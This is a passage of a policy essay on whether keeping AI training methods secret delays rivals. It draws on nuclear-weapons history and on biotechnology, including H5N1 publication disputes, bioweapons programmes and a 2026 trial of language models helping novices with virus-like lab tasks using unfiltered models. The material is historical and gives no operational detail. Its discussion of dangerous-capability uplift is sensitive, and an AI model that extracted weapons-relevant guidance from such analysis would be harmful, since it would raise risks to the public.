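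A state can use channels that a company cannot, such as intelligence services and orders to domestic companies to share their know-how. But export controls may leave it short of chips, which slows its progress and lengthens the delay from each missing technique. In April 2026 Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American frontier. That lag is the combined effect of chips, methods and distillation. If a state already has the technique or an adequate substitute, withholding it no longer delays the state but can still deprive defenders of better tools.

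Secrecy might also push a state to rely less on the leader. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind that gets 81% of its progress from diffusion needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. A follower with the same lag and initial speed that gets only 41% from diffusion needs 7.6 months, because progress from its own research doesn't slow as the gap closes. If secrecy forced a rival to build up its own strong research, the rival could therefore catch up sooner when the leader later stopped, even if the lead looked the same.

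A small group would rarely train a large model itself. It would download one, so the relevant delay is how long open-weight developers take to match the leader. A small group that did train its own model might be delayed more than other developers. Suppose its budget is fixed and chips provide twice as much computing per dollar every two years. Lacking a technique that makes training ten times as efficient would then delay it by about 19 months if public methods also become three times as efficient each year, and by more than six years if public methods stop improving.

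In cybersecurity this delay has been short. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, cited by Commey, leading open-weight models in July 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in the institute's 2025 tests. Counting only model use at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

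A small group may be able to download a model but not have the hardware to run it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model, but recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A small group may have to rent hardware or use a weaker model. If it wants to add a dangerous skill to the model, the bottleneck could be the lack of a data recipe or a set of tasks. Withholding techniques for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may therefore hold back small groups more than withholding a better way to run thousands of chips.

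### What the leaders lose

The leading developers also learn from one another, so withholding can slow them too. Pilz and colleagues write that when none of them publishes, new methods spread among developers only through leaks, independent discovery and staff who change employers. How much the companies lose depends on how much their discoveries overlap.

Suppose three leading companies each find different techniques every year that give a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. Each company gains 1.5³, or about 3.4-fold, a year if they share the techniques, but only 1.5-fold if they keep them secret. With training compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year with sharing and sixfold without it. A capability that needs a hundred times today's effective compute then arrives after 21 months with sharing and 31 months without it.

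This ten-month difference is an upper limit under these assumptions. If all three companies find the same techniques, sharing adds nothing to their efficiency, though it would spare them duplicate experiments. Hiring and leaks also spread some of what the companies don't publish. Secrecy may also encourage research, since a company has more reason to fund it if it can keep the profits from what it discovers. Nobody has measured the net effect of secrecy, and Gan's model leaves out leaders learning from each other.

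Still, the delay to leaders could be as large as the delay that a secret imposes on followers. Slowing only the followers lengthens the time between the first dangerous model and the next ones, while slowing the leaders postpones the first one. That gives people longer to prepare with the tools they have, but it also delays the better models that could help defenders.

### Using the time

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. In cybersecurity, developers can use this time to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave large American technology companies early access to Mythos. The launch partners had about two months before Anthropic extended the programme to roughly 150 more organisations.

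*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these companies with Chinese and Russian companies that had no access. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they were disclosed fell by about 70% relative to Chinese companies and about 60% relative to large companies elsewhere.

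The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because when companies disclose more than twice as many flaws, the exploited share falls by more than half even if attackers exploit the same number as before. Mosk found no change in the number exploited. The extra disclosures could have led to more attacks and did not, but the study cannot show that attacks became rarer. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the repairs.

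Project Glasswing relied on withholding a finished model. Secret training methods can protect such a head start only by making it harder for a rival to build an equivalent model in the meantime. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish first. If they deploy protection at a rate μ, adversaries obtain the capability at a rate λ, and the developer never releases the model, the chance is:

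μ ÷ (μ + λ)

If defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5 a year) and the total rate λ is 3.0, as in the earlier example, they finish first in 45% of cases, ignoring the adversary's training time. Closing the publication channel lowers λ to 2.0 and raises their chance to 56%. If defenders need two years on average, the same closure raises it only from 14% to 20%. A few extra months therefore help most where people can act quickly, as software companies can, and much less where protection requires new equipment or habits.

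Governments could also use a lead to negotiate, though a lead doesn't by itself produce an agreement. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer American lead over China would give more time to manage risks and more influence in international talks. Anthropic similarly argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies should stay ahead so they can shape the rules for AI, though the company would profit from such a policy.

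A leader could instead pause to work on safety. In Gan's scenario, halving diffusion lets it pause for 15.2 months rather than 12 without losing its lead. The estimated chance of a global catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%, compared with 80% if both countries race. These percentages depend on assumed risks. More than half of the reduction comes from the longer pause, so a leader that spent the extra three months training its next model would lose most of the benefit.

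## Secrecy and skill in nuclear weapons programmes

Physicists and governments have tried before to gain time by withholding knowledge. In 1939 a few scientists tried to keep Nazi Germany from learning how to build an atomic bomb, and after the war the United States wrote nuclear secrecy into law. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and historians know a good deal about how the first of them built theirs, including which delays came from secrecy and which had other causes.

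### Szilard's plan for silence

In a nuclear chain reaction, atoms release particles called neutrons as they split, and these neutrons split more atoms. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of such a reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain it. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work and considered secrecy alien to science.

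In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and preparing for it.

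On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing and that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was studying fission but not asking for secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi to delay publication, and Fermi then asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support,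 and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted the plan would work. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper, also joined.

Joliot refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, attributes this to a single published letter, but Weart finds several reasons. Joliot believed in open science. His group expected others to publish first if it kept quiet, which could cost it the money to develop nuclear power. As far as the group knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and a request from Fermi or Bohr would have carried more weight. A news agency had also wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the French discovery.

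Columbia then released its papers. Joliot's next paper, in April, estimated how many neutrons each split produces and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the paper may have prompted Soviet scientists to do the same. The plan could have hidden only the measurements that turned the possibility of a bomb into a project, not the basic idea. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, 1986) shows that in 1939 it was common knowledge that a bomb of enormous power had come closer.

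### The graphite result

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans did not. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to act. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already held back his own long paper on nuclear reactors. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it low enough for graphite, a form of carbon, to be used in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually made the same request, and Fermi kept the figure secret.

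German physicists made the same measurement later in 1940 and got it wrong, probably because their graphite was impure. They turned to heavy water but never had enough of it. French physicists who had fled to Britain also overestimated the absorption, but colleagues later checked their figure against Fermi's. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

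How much the error mattered is disputed. Some historians argue that German army officials learned of it and still preferred heavy water, because they thought very pure graphite would cost too much. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013), an article in a CIA journal, also notes that Germany decided against a full bomb project at about the time President Roosevelt first approved the American one, in October 1941. A better reactor material would not have produced a bomb without such a project, though it might have made officials more willing to fund the project.

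Another weakness of Szilard's informal censorship was that it relied on scientists to recognise which of their results were dangerous. In the spring of 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper that pointed to an easier route to a bomb. A few weeks later two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route because they had not seen its connection with fission.

Protests came from as far away as Britain, and the physicist Gregory Breit used them to set up a formal system. He asked journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided what they could print. Authors would get credit later, when the committee published their papers with the original dates. Within weeks, no sensitive American work on fission was reaching print, without any government involvement. The German advance through France at the time helped him win support. Ernest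 Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier.

### Silence as a signal

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and a colleague in Leningrad discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then serving in the Soviet air force, searched foreign journals for responses to the discovery. He found none, and almost nothing on fission from the leading American physicists, who had been publishing on it constantly two years before. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

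The Soviet government resumed work on uranium later that year. It already had reports from spies in Britain, so Flerov's letter may not have been decisive. But his inference was correct, and he drew it from public journals alone. By hiding what the Americans knew, Breit's committee had revealed which subject the Americans thought important.

Flerov noticed the silence because the same people had recently published so much on the subject. An AI company that stops publishing on one technique while still writing about others risks drawing attention to that technique in the same way. The leading companies now disclose so little about training that rivals would have trouble spotting a new gap. Broad secrecy therefore conceals a company's priorities better than selective secrecy, but it also withholds far more harmless information.

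### What espionage saved the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, as a member of a British team. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description and diagram of the bomb that the Americans tested the following month. Later that year the material reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, and a few trusted colleagues. They were already working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy one that worked (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*, chapter with Graham Spinardi).

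The Soviet copy of the American bomb took four years, slightly longer than the original. When Khariton requested 70 people for the first design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat the calculations and tests. The worst difficulties were in engineering, and in 1948 the laboratory brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to lead that work.

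Historians mostly estimate that espionage saved one to three years, but they can only guess how long the programme would have taken without spies. Khariton had a reason to play down the spies' contribution, since acknowledging it reduced the credit due to his scientists. Even by his account, the team learned from the documents which approaches it could skip. The Americans had pursued several in parallel because they did not know which would work.

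The Soviet Union also had to build an entire industry to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. If the date of the first bomb depended mainly on that industry, getting a design two years early would have brought the date forward by much less than two years.

### Britain on its own

More than twenty members of the British team had worked at Los Alamos. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended cooperation with Britain, which had to leave its written records behind. When Britain started its own project in 1947, the former team members wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the American work.

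MacKenzie and Spinardi show that this hope mostly failed. Each member had seen only part of the laboratory's work, and could know what a component should look like without knowing how to make it. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment, made in 1944, assumed fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon itself. The team changed the design twice and solved some problems only in the last months before the October 1952 test.

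Collins's laser builders needed contact with a laboratory that had a working laser. Britain's nuclear weapons programme had similar contact but still took a year longer than the Soviet programme, which had only documents. Other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on fissile material. Experience evidently could not make up for these shortages of staff and money.

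The British test also encouraged France, where many had thought that only a superpower could afford such a programme. In 1954, the French government committed itself to building a bomb.

### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials wanted to know how close a country could get to building a nuclear bomb without secret information. In the spring of 1964, Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design one from public sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published the records of the project that the government has released.

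The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through a facial expression. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of effort. The physicists didn't learn whether they were on the right track until after their final briefing, when a weapons designer told them that their bomb would have worked, with a force comparable to the one dropped on Hiroshima.

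The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy about the design was not enough to stop a determined country, even in 1967. The physicists pointed out that, unlike the wartime scientists, they knew a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors.

But they built nothing, and they assumed that their imaginary country already had factories and support laboratories. A colleague estimated that producing the fissile material would take a $60 million plant and several hundred people. James Frank, who edited the project's report, ranked the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. He thought stolen blueprints might provide some basic facts, but understanding was much harder to pass on.

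### Secret from birth

The three physicists needed security clearances before they started, although they read only public literature. Their own notes were secret under the "born classified" rule, which makes nuclear weapons information secret from its creation. The government still withholds even the list of published works they consulted, which would save a reader much of the search for useful sources.

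In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, an outsider who had worked out the bomb's design largely from public sources. The Department of Energy got a court to block the article temporarily but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether "born classified" is constitutional.

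According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the lawsuit backfired. It drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses, since the government would hardly have sued over wrong ones. It also led civil libertarians to take up collecting such information as a cause. A student working for one group found a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it after declassifying it by mistake. A company that sues over a leaked training method faces the same problem, because competitors can infer from the lawsuit that the leak is worth reading.

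### Skills that documents do not contain

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, and that people could partly lose the ability if they stopped building them. Their evidence comes from the wartime project, interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories, and the history of how the bomb spread.

The basic physics was well understood when Los Alamos opened in 1943, and some physicists expected the rest to be easy. Most difficulties turned out to be practical, and solving them took a large organisation. Designers interviewed decades later still relied on judgement they had learned by working beside older colleagues and watching tests. Production workers had their own skills. "Documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication," according to one source the chapter quotes. Designers therefore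 have to judge whether two weapons built to the same design can be treated as identical.

Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress such skills. But colleagues who favoured a ban agreed that the skills mattered, and so did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have preferred to credit their programs.

The United States later lost one of these skills by accident. Around 2000 it decided to refurbish a type of warhead containing a material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had left. Relearning the process delayed the refurbishment by about a year. The United States recovered the skill with the help of plenty of money and samples of the original material.

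The dates in MacKenzie and Spinardi's chapter show that later programmes took longer than the first:

| Country | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Help from an earlier design team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | stolen documents |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | former Los Alamos staff |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | none known |
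| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | limited Soviet help |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | unclear |

If documents were enough to build a bomb, later programmes would probably have been faster than the American one. But those countries also had to produce fissile material, often with less money and urgency than wartime America, and the dates don't show how much of the time went to that work rather than to design.

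Livermore offers clearer evidence about the role of skill, because it could use the existing American stock of nuclear material and had access to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until 1955. The evidence is still mixed, because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs. The first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have worked.

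Other countries struggled even when they had good documents. American officials say that China gave Pakistan a proven design, yet Pakistan needed several years to master it. Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly and bought equipment and software abroad, but it still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme after some fifteen years. A shortage of skilled people and a 1981 Israeli air raid on its reactor were two of the causes. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan reportedly offered to sell Libya a complete weapons system, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but does not stop a country with time and resources.

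### Centrifuges and ordinary engineers

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is more pessimistic about controlling technology. He studied the history of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 of the countries succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thinks that nearly every state could now build the basic 1960s type without foreign help, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

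His explanation is that the technology stood still while countries' general engineering skills improved. Access to technology was a real constraint until the 1970s and 1980s. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that American experts have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict technology or reduce demand, and doubts that one article will settle the debate.

Kemp's findings conflict less with MacKenzie and Spinardi's than they seem to, because he studied how countries make fissile material and they studied how countries turn it into a weapon. The need for skill can also be a serious barrier for one generation and a minor one for the next. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that civilian nuclear industries can supply some of the tacit knowledge, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude weapon.

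### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Ord (2022) recommends reading the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how far skill can substitute for the scarce material. No amount of skill replaces fissile material, whereas better training methods let a developer manage with fewer chips. A leaked training method therefore weakens controls on chips in a way that a leaked bomb design does not weaken controls on uranium. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is also poor evidence that secrecy works, because controls on material may explain most of it.

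AI engineers can also practise far more than bomb designers could, because they can try an idea on a small model within a day. A nuclear test is expensive and hard to hide, and the Nth Country physicists had to wait for an expert to assess their work. A missing skill should therefore delay an AI developer for less time than it delayed a bomb programme, except where faults appear only in the largest training runs.

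Skilled people were also scarcer and less mobile in weapons work than they are in AI. Dennis writes that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 fully experienced designers, and that training one took roughly ten years. Governments kept such people from working for rivals. AI companies recruit openly from one another, so a company that is behind can gain by hiring the kind of tacit knowledge that the Soviet Union had to recreate.

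Commercial incentives both encourage and undermine secrecy. Joliot's group feared losing credit and funding if it kept quiet, and Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra for papers they could not publish. AI companies already pay researchers well for unpublished work and profit from keeping it secret, so they need no war or treaty to make them withhold methods. But unlike weapons laboratories, which had no customers, AI companies have to sell their models, and this shows rivals what is possible and gives them answers to train on.

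Finally, someone who steals a bomb design still needs years of work to build the bomb, and a stolen bomb works only once. Anyone with suitable chips can run a stolen AI model immediately and copy it without limit. The nuclear record therefore offers some hope that the need for skill will slow down people who steal training methods, but not people who steal the weights. Dangerous AI abilities are also harder to lose through disuse. If engineers stopped training large models for a generation, much of their skill might disappear, but the models they had saved would still run.

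## Publication limits and laboratory skill in biotechnology

A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. Guarding materials gives less protection in biology, because many dangerous microbes occur in nature and multiply, so more depends on what people know and can do. Biologists have tried to limit dangerous work by pausing experiments and withholding results, and they have argued for decades about whether someone could repeat the work from the published papers alone.

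### A pause on experiments, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that this could turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a few colleagues at MIT, and in July they published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference had assessed the risks. Time's *Doomsday* lists the experiments the group considered most dangerous, which involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

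Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and reporters present, and concluded that the work should resume under strict guidelines.

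*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) gives several reasons for this success. The scientists who raised the alarm were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments, which won them public trust. They reached an agreement before an organised opposition formed. They also wanted the research to continue and preferred to write the rules themselves. Berg doubts that the same process would work where people have money at stake or disagree about basic values. The pause was also short and narrow, so scientists gave up little by obeying it, which probably helped.

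The moratorium restricted experiments but not publication, so in 1974 anyone could still read how to join pieces of DNA. Szilard and his allies had done the reverse in 1939, when they kept experimenting but tried to stop publication. The pause could prevent accidents in laboratories that obeyed it, but it could do little about a secret weapons programme. Critics later complained that the conference had ignored biological warfare, and Berg answers that such uses seemed far off. But the Soviet Union went on making biological weapons after signing a treaty against them in 1972, and outsiders could not check whether its secret laboratories observed the pause.

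It is also doubtful that the moratorium prevented any harm. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The case shows that a small research community can pause its work for a few months, but it gives little evidence about whether a pause would contain a real danger.

### Two influenza papers, 2011–12

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the patients known to have caught it. That year Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin reported altered forms of the virus that could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

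In December 2011 the government's advisory board on biosecurity, the NSABB, recommended removing key details before publication. The board feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses (CIDRAP, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, 2012). The following month Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and later extended the pause to about a year.

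The board reversed its position on 30 March 2012 after reading revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). The board thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse and could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The health secretary agreed in April, and journals published both papers by the end of June.

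The dispute therefore delayed the details by about six months. The main result was already public because Fouchier had described it at a conference in September 2011, and the argument over censorship then made it famous. The board's first plan also required a system for giving the withheld details to vaccine researchers and health officials who needed them, which the government did not have ready. The delay did give officials time to act. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* dates the first American policy on research of this kind to 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider.

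It is unclear how much a terrorist could have done with the details. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, that begins with this dispute. One of the two studies took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, and its large team could not have put all its experience into an eight-page article. A novice would have gained little from the article, but an experienced virologist would have gained more because it showed which attempts had worked and so which experiments to skip.

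Researchers ended their pause in January 2013. In late 2014 the US government imposed another by stopping funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and lifted it three years later. Like the 1974 moratorium, this pause limited experiments, but people could still read about earlier ones.

### A withheld sequence and a paper that journals declined

In 2013 researchers at California's health department reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. They believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to let them publish the discovery but withhold the genetic sequence until a treatment was available.

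This secrecy had a narrower aim than the censorship of the influenza papers, and a clear condition for ending it. But other laboratories could not check the claim from the paper alone. Government scientists elsewhere studied the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. The sequence became public within about two years. Withholding it gave people time to prepare for a threat that was much smaller than its discoverers feared, but probably also made it harder for others to find that out.

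The horsepox case shows how little one journal can do by refusing a paper. A Canadian team led by David Evans reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had apparently died out in nature. The press reported the team's success in 2017, while two prominent journals declined the paper. PLOS ONE published it in January 2018 after conducting its own review of the risks. Critics thought the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, while Evans thought people needed to know that this was already possible. The refusals delayed publication of the details by some months at most.

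### American policy since 2024

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined several older rules into one policy on research with dangerous microbes, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a stricter policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the agency's May and June 2025 notices on carrying out the order. The replacement policy took more than 14 months.

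A United States Government (2026) policy issued on 20 July prohibits federal funding for experiments that would, for example, make a microbe more harmful or easier to spread, if serious harm to society could result. If an experiment only might have such an outcome, an independent body must review the proposal before an agency may fund it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) interprets the policy as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

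The policy covers publication in much less detail. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and a project's safety plan can include warning a journal before submission. But the policy only suggests that editors consider a stricter review. It also permits purely computational research, including designing new biological agents on a computer, unless a country or institution of concern takes part. A White House office will convene a group to follow developments where AI and biology overlap.

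After fifty years of such disputes, American policy still mainly restricts what people do in laboratories. It applies through federal grants, so it doesn't bind companies that take no federal money, though a working group will consider further rules. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's broad categories will hamper the response to future outbreaks. It also reports that the policy is expected to take effect in mid-November 2026. The May 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their own guidance.

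### Programmes that had money and documents

Ouagrham-Gormley disputes the usual assumption among people who want to restrict publication that a competent reader could use what a paper says. She did more than a decade of research, including two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had made biological weapons. Her book compares the American and Soviet programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

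In all five she found that weapons took longer and cost more than the money and materials would suggest, partly because living organisms change and react to small differences in handling, whereas uranium behaves predictably. Laboratories constantly adjust written procedures to local conditions and rarely record what they changed. The right people could put some of this knowledge into words if they met, as with Collins's lasers, but people can acquire other parts only by working together for a long time.

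Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that how a bioweapons programme manages and divides its work can matter as much as its expertise. Rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led Soviet staff to concentrate on following the correct procedure, and sometimes to fake results. The American programme was poorly coordinated and had low priority. Both programmes had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites, even though they were sending documents to their own colleagues.

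These barriers did not stop the Soviet Union, however. According to Eden's introduction to the roundtable, it made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and large quantities of smallpox and plague. Poor organisation made the programme wasteful, but a large state had the resources to sustain it.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its biological weapons failed even though it had ample money and members with scientific degrees. When it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for greater secrecy, it lost some of the know-how it had built up. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo and harmed nobody, because the bacteria came from a harmless vaccine strain. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a later study based on interviews with members, some of them on death row.

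Aum's failure is good evidence that money and literature are not enough, but it is only one case, and the group did make a chemical weapon that killed people. Ouagrham-Gormley argues more generally that secrecy damages a secret programme itself, because people who must hide their work cannot freely recruit, ask for advice or compare results.

The same argument changed the debate about a Soviet "brain drain", the fear that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Vogel notes in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that how such skills spread is still poorly understood. *Bioweapons proliferation*, an article about scientists from a Kazakh weapons facility, finds the usual ideas about tacit knowledge too crude for judging the threat. If a team holds the skill jointly, one scientist who emigrates takes only part of it, but several who leave together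 could take much more.

### Whether tools replace skill

All five programmes began in the twentieth century. Since then, biologists have bought kits for tasks that once took practice, ordered DNA from commercial suppliers and automated routine work. *The WMDP Benchmark (2024)*, a test of dangerous knowledge in language models, objects that automation, outsourcing and wider access to laboratories may remove today's bottlenecks. Eden (2016) asks whether Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusions will hold for new gene-editing methods and leaves the question open.

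In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create. This is often true when a tool is new, but it is less convincing for one that has been on sale for twenty years, because suppliers have good reason to make their products easy to use. In nuclear technology, the centrifuge stayed the same while ordinary engineering improved enough to build it.

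She also opposes restrictions on publication. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* praises the book but disagrees with her on both points. One can accept her history and still want to withhold some papers. If tacit knowledge is scarce today but tools gradually replace it, a paper that is useless to a novice now may be useful to one in ten years, and nobody can withdraw it then.

### A trial with 153 novices

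Language models could lower the skill barrier further by answering a beginner's questions as they arise. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)* found no good evidence that the models of its time added meaningful risk beyond what was already available on the internet. But most earlier studies had tested written plans and answers rather than laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial so far of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus, but used harmless material. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic,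 Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants received no instruction in laboratory techniques, only safety rules and a short course in using language models.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) succeeded in all three central tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is one person, so it does not mean that the models did harm.

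The trial also does not show that the models were useless. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not originally planned. It suggests that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean a modest hindrance, to 2.6. People with models also got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

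The results for individual tasks are more informative about tacit knowledge. Among people without language models, 55% managed to grow cells, as did 69% of those with them. Experts had expected this to be hard for beginners, because biologists traditionally learn it beside an experienced colleague. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. Instructional videos, which Collins's laser builders did not have in 1970, can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, so beginners can pick up some of what Ouagrham-Gormley calls tacit without meeting an expert.

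In another task, choosing the right materials, the models often gave wrong answers. The novices could not tell, and they ordered correct materials no more often than the other group. Here they lacked accurate explicit knowledge, which better models could supply. The low success rates therefore do not prove that beginners fail because they lack manual skill.

Later models are much stronger, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial using 2026 models. Participants had it easier than an attacker would in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study in their free time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

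### The case against relying on tacit knowledge

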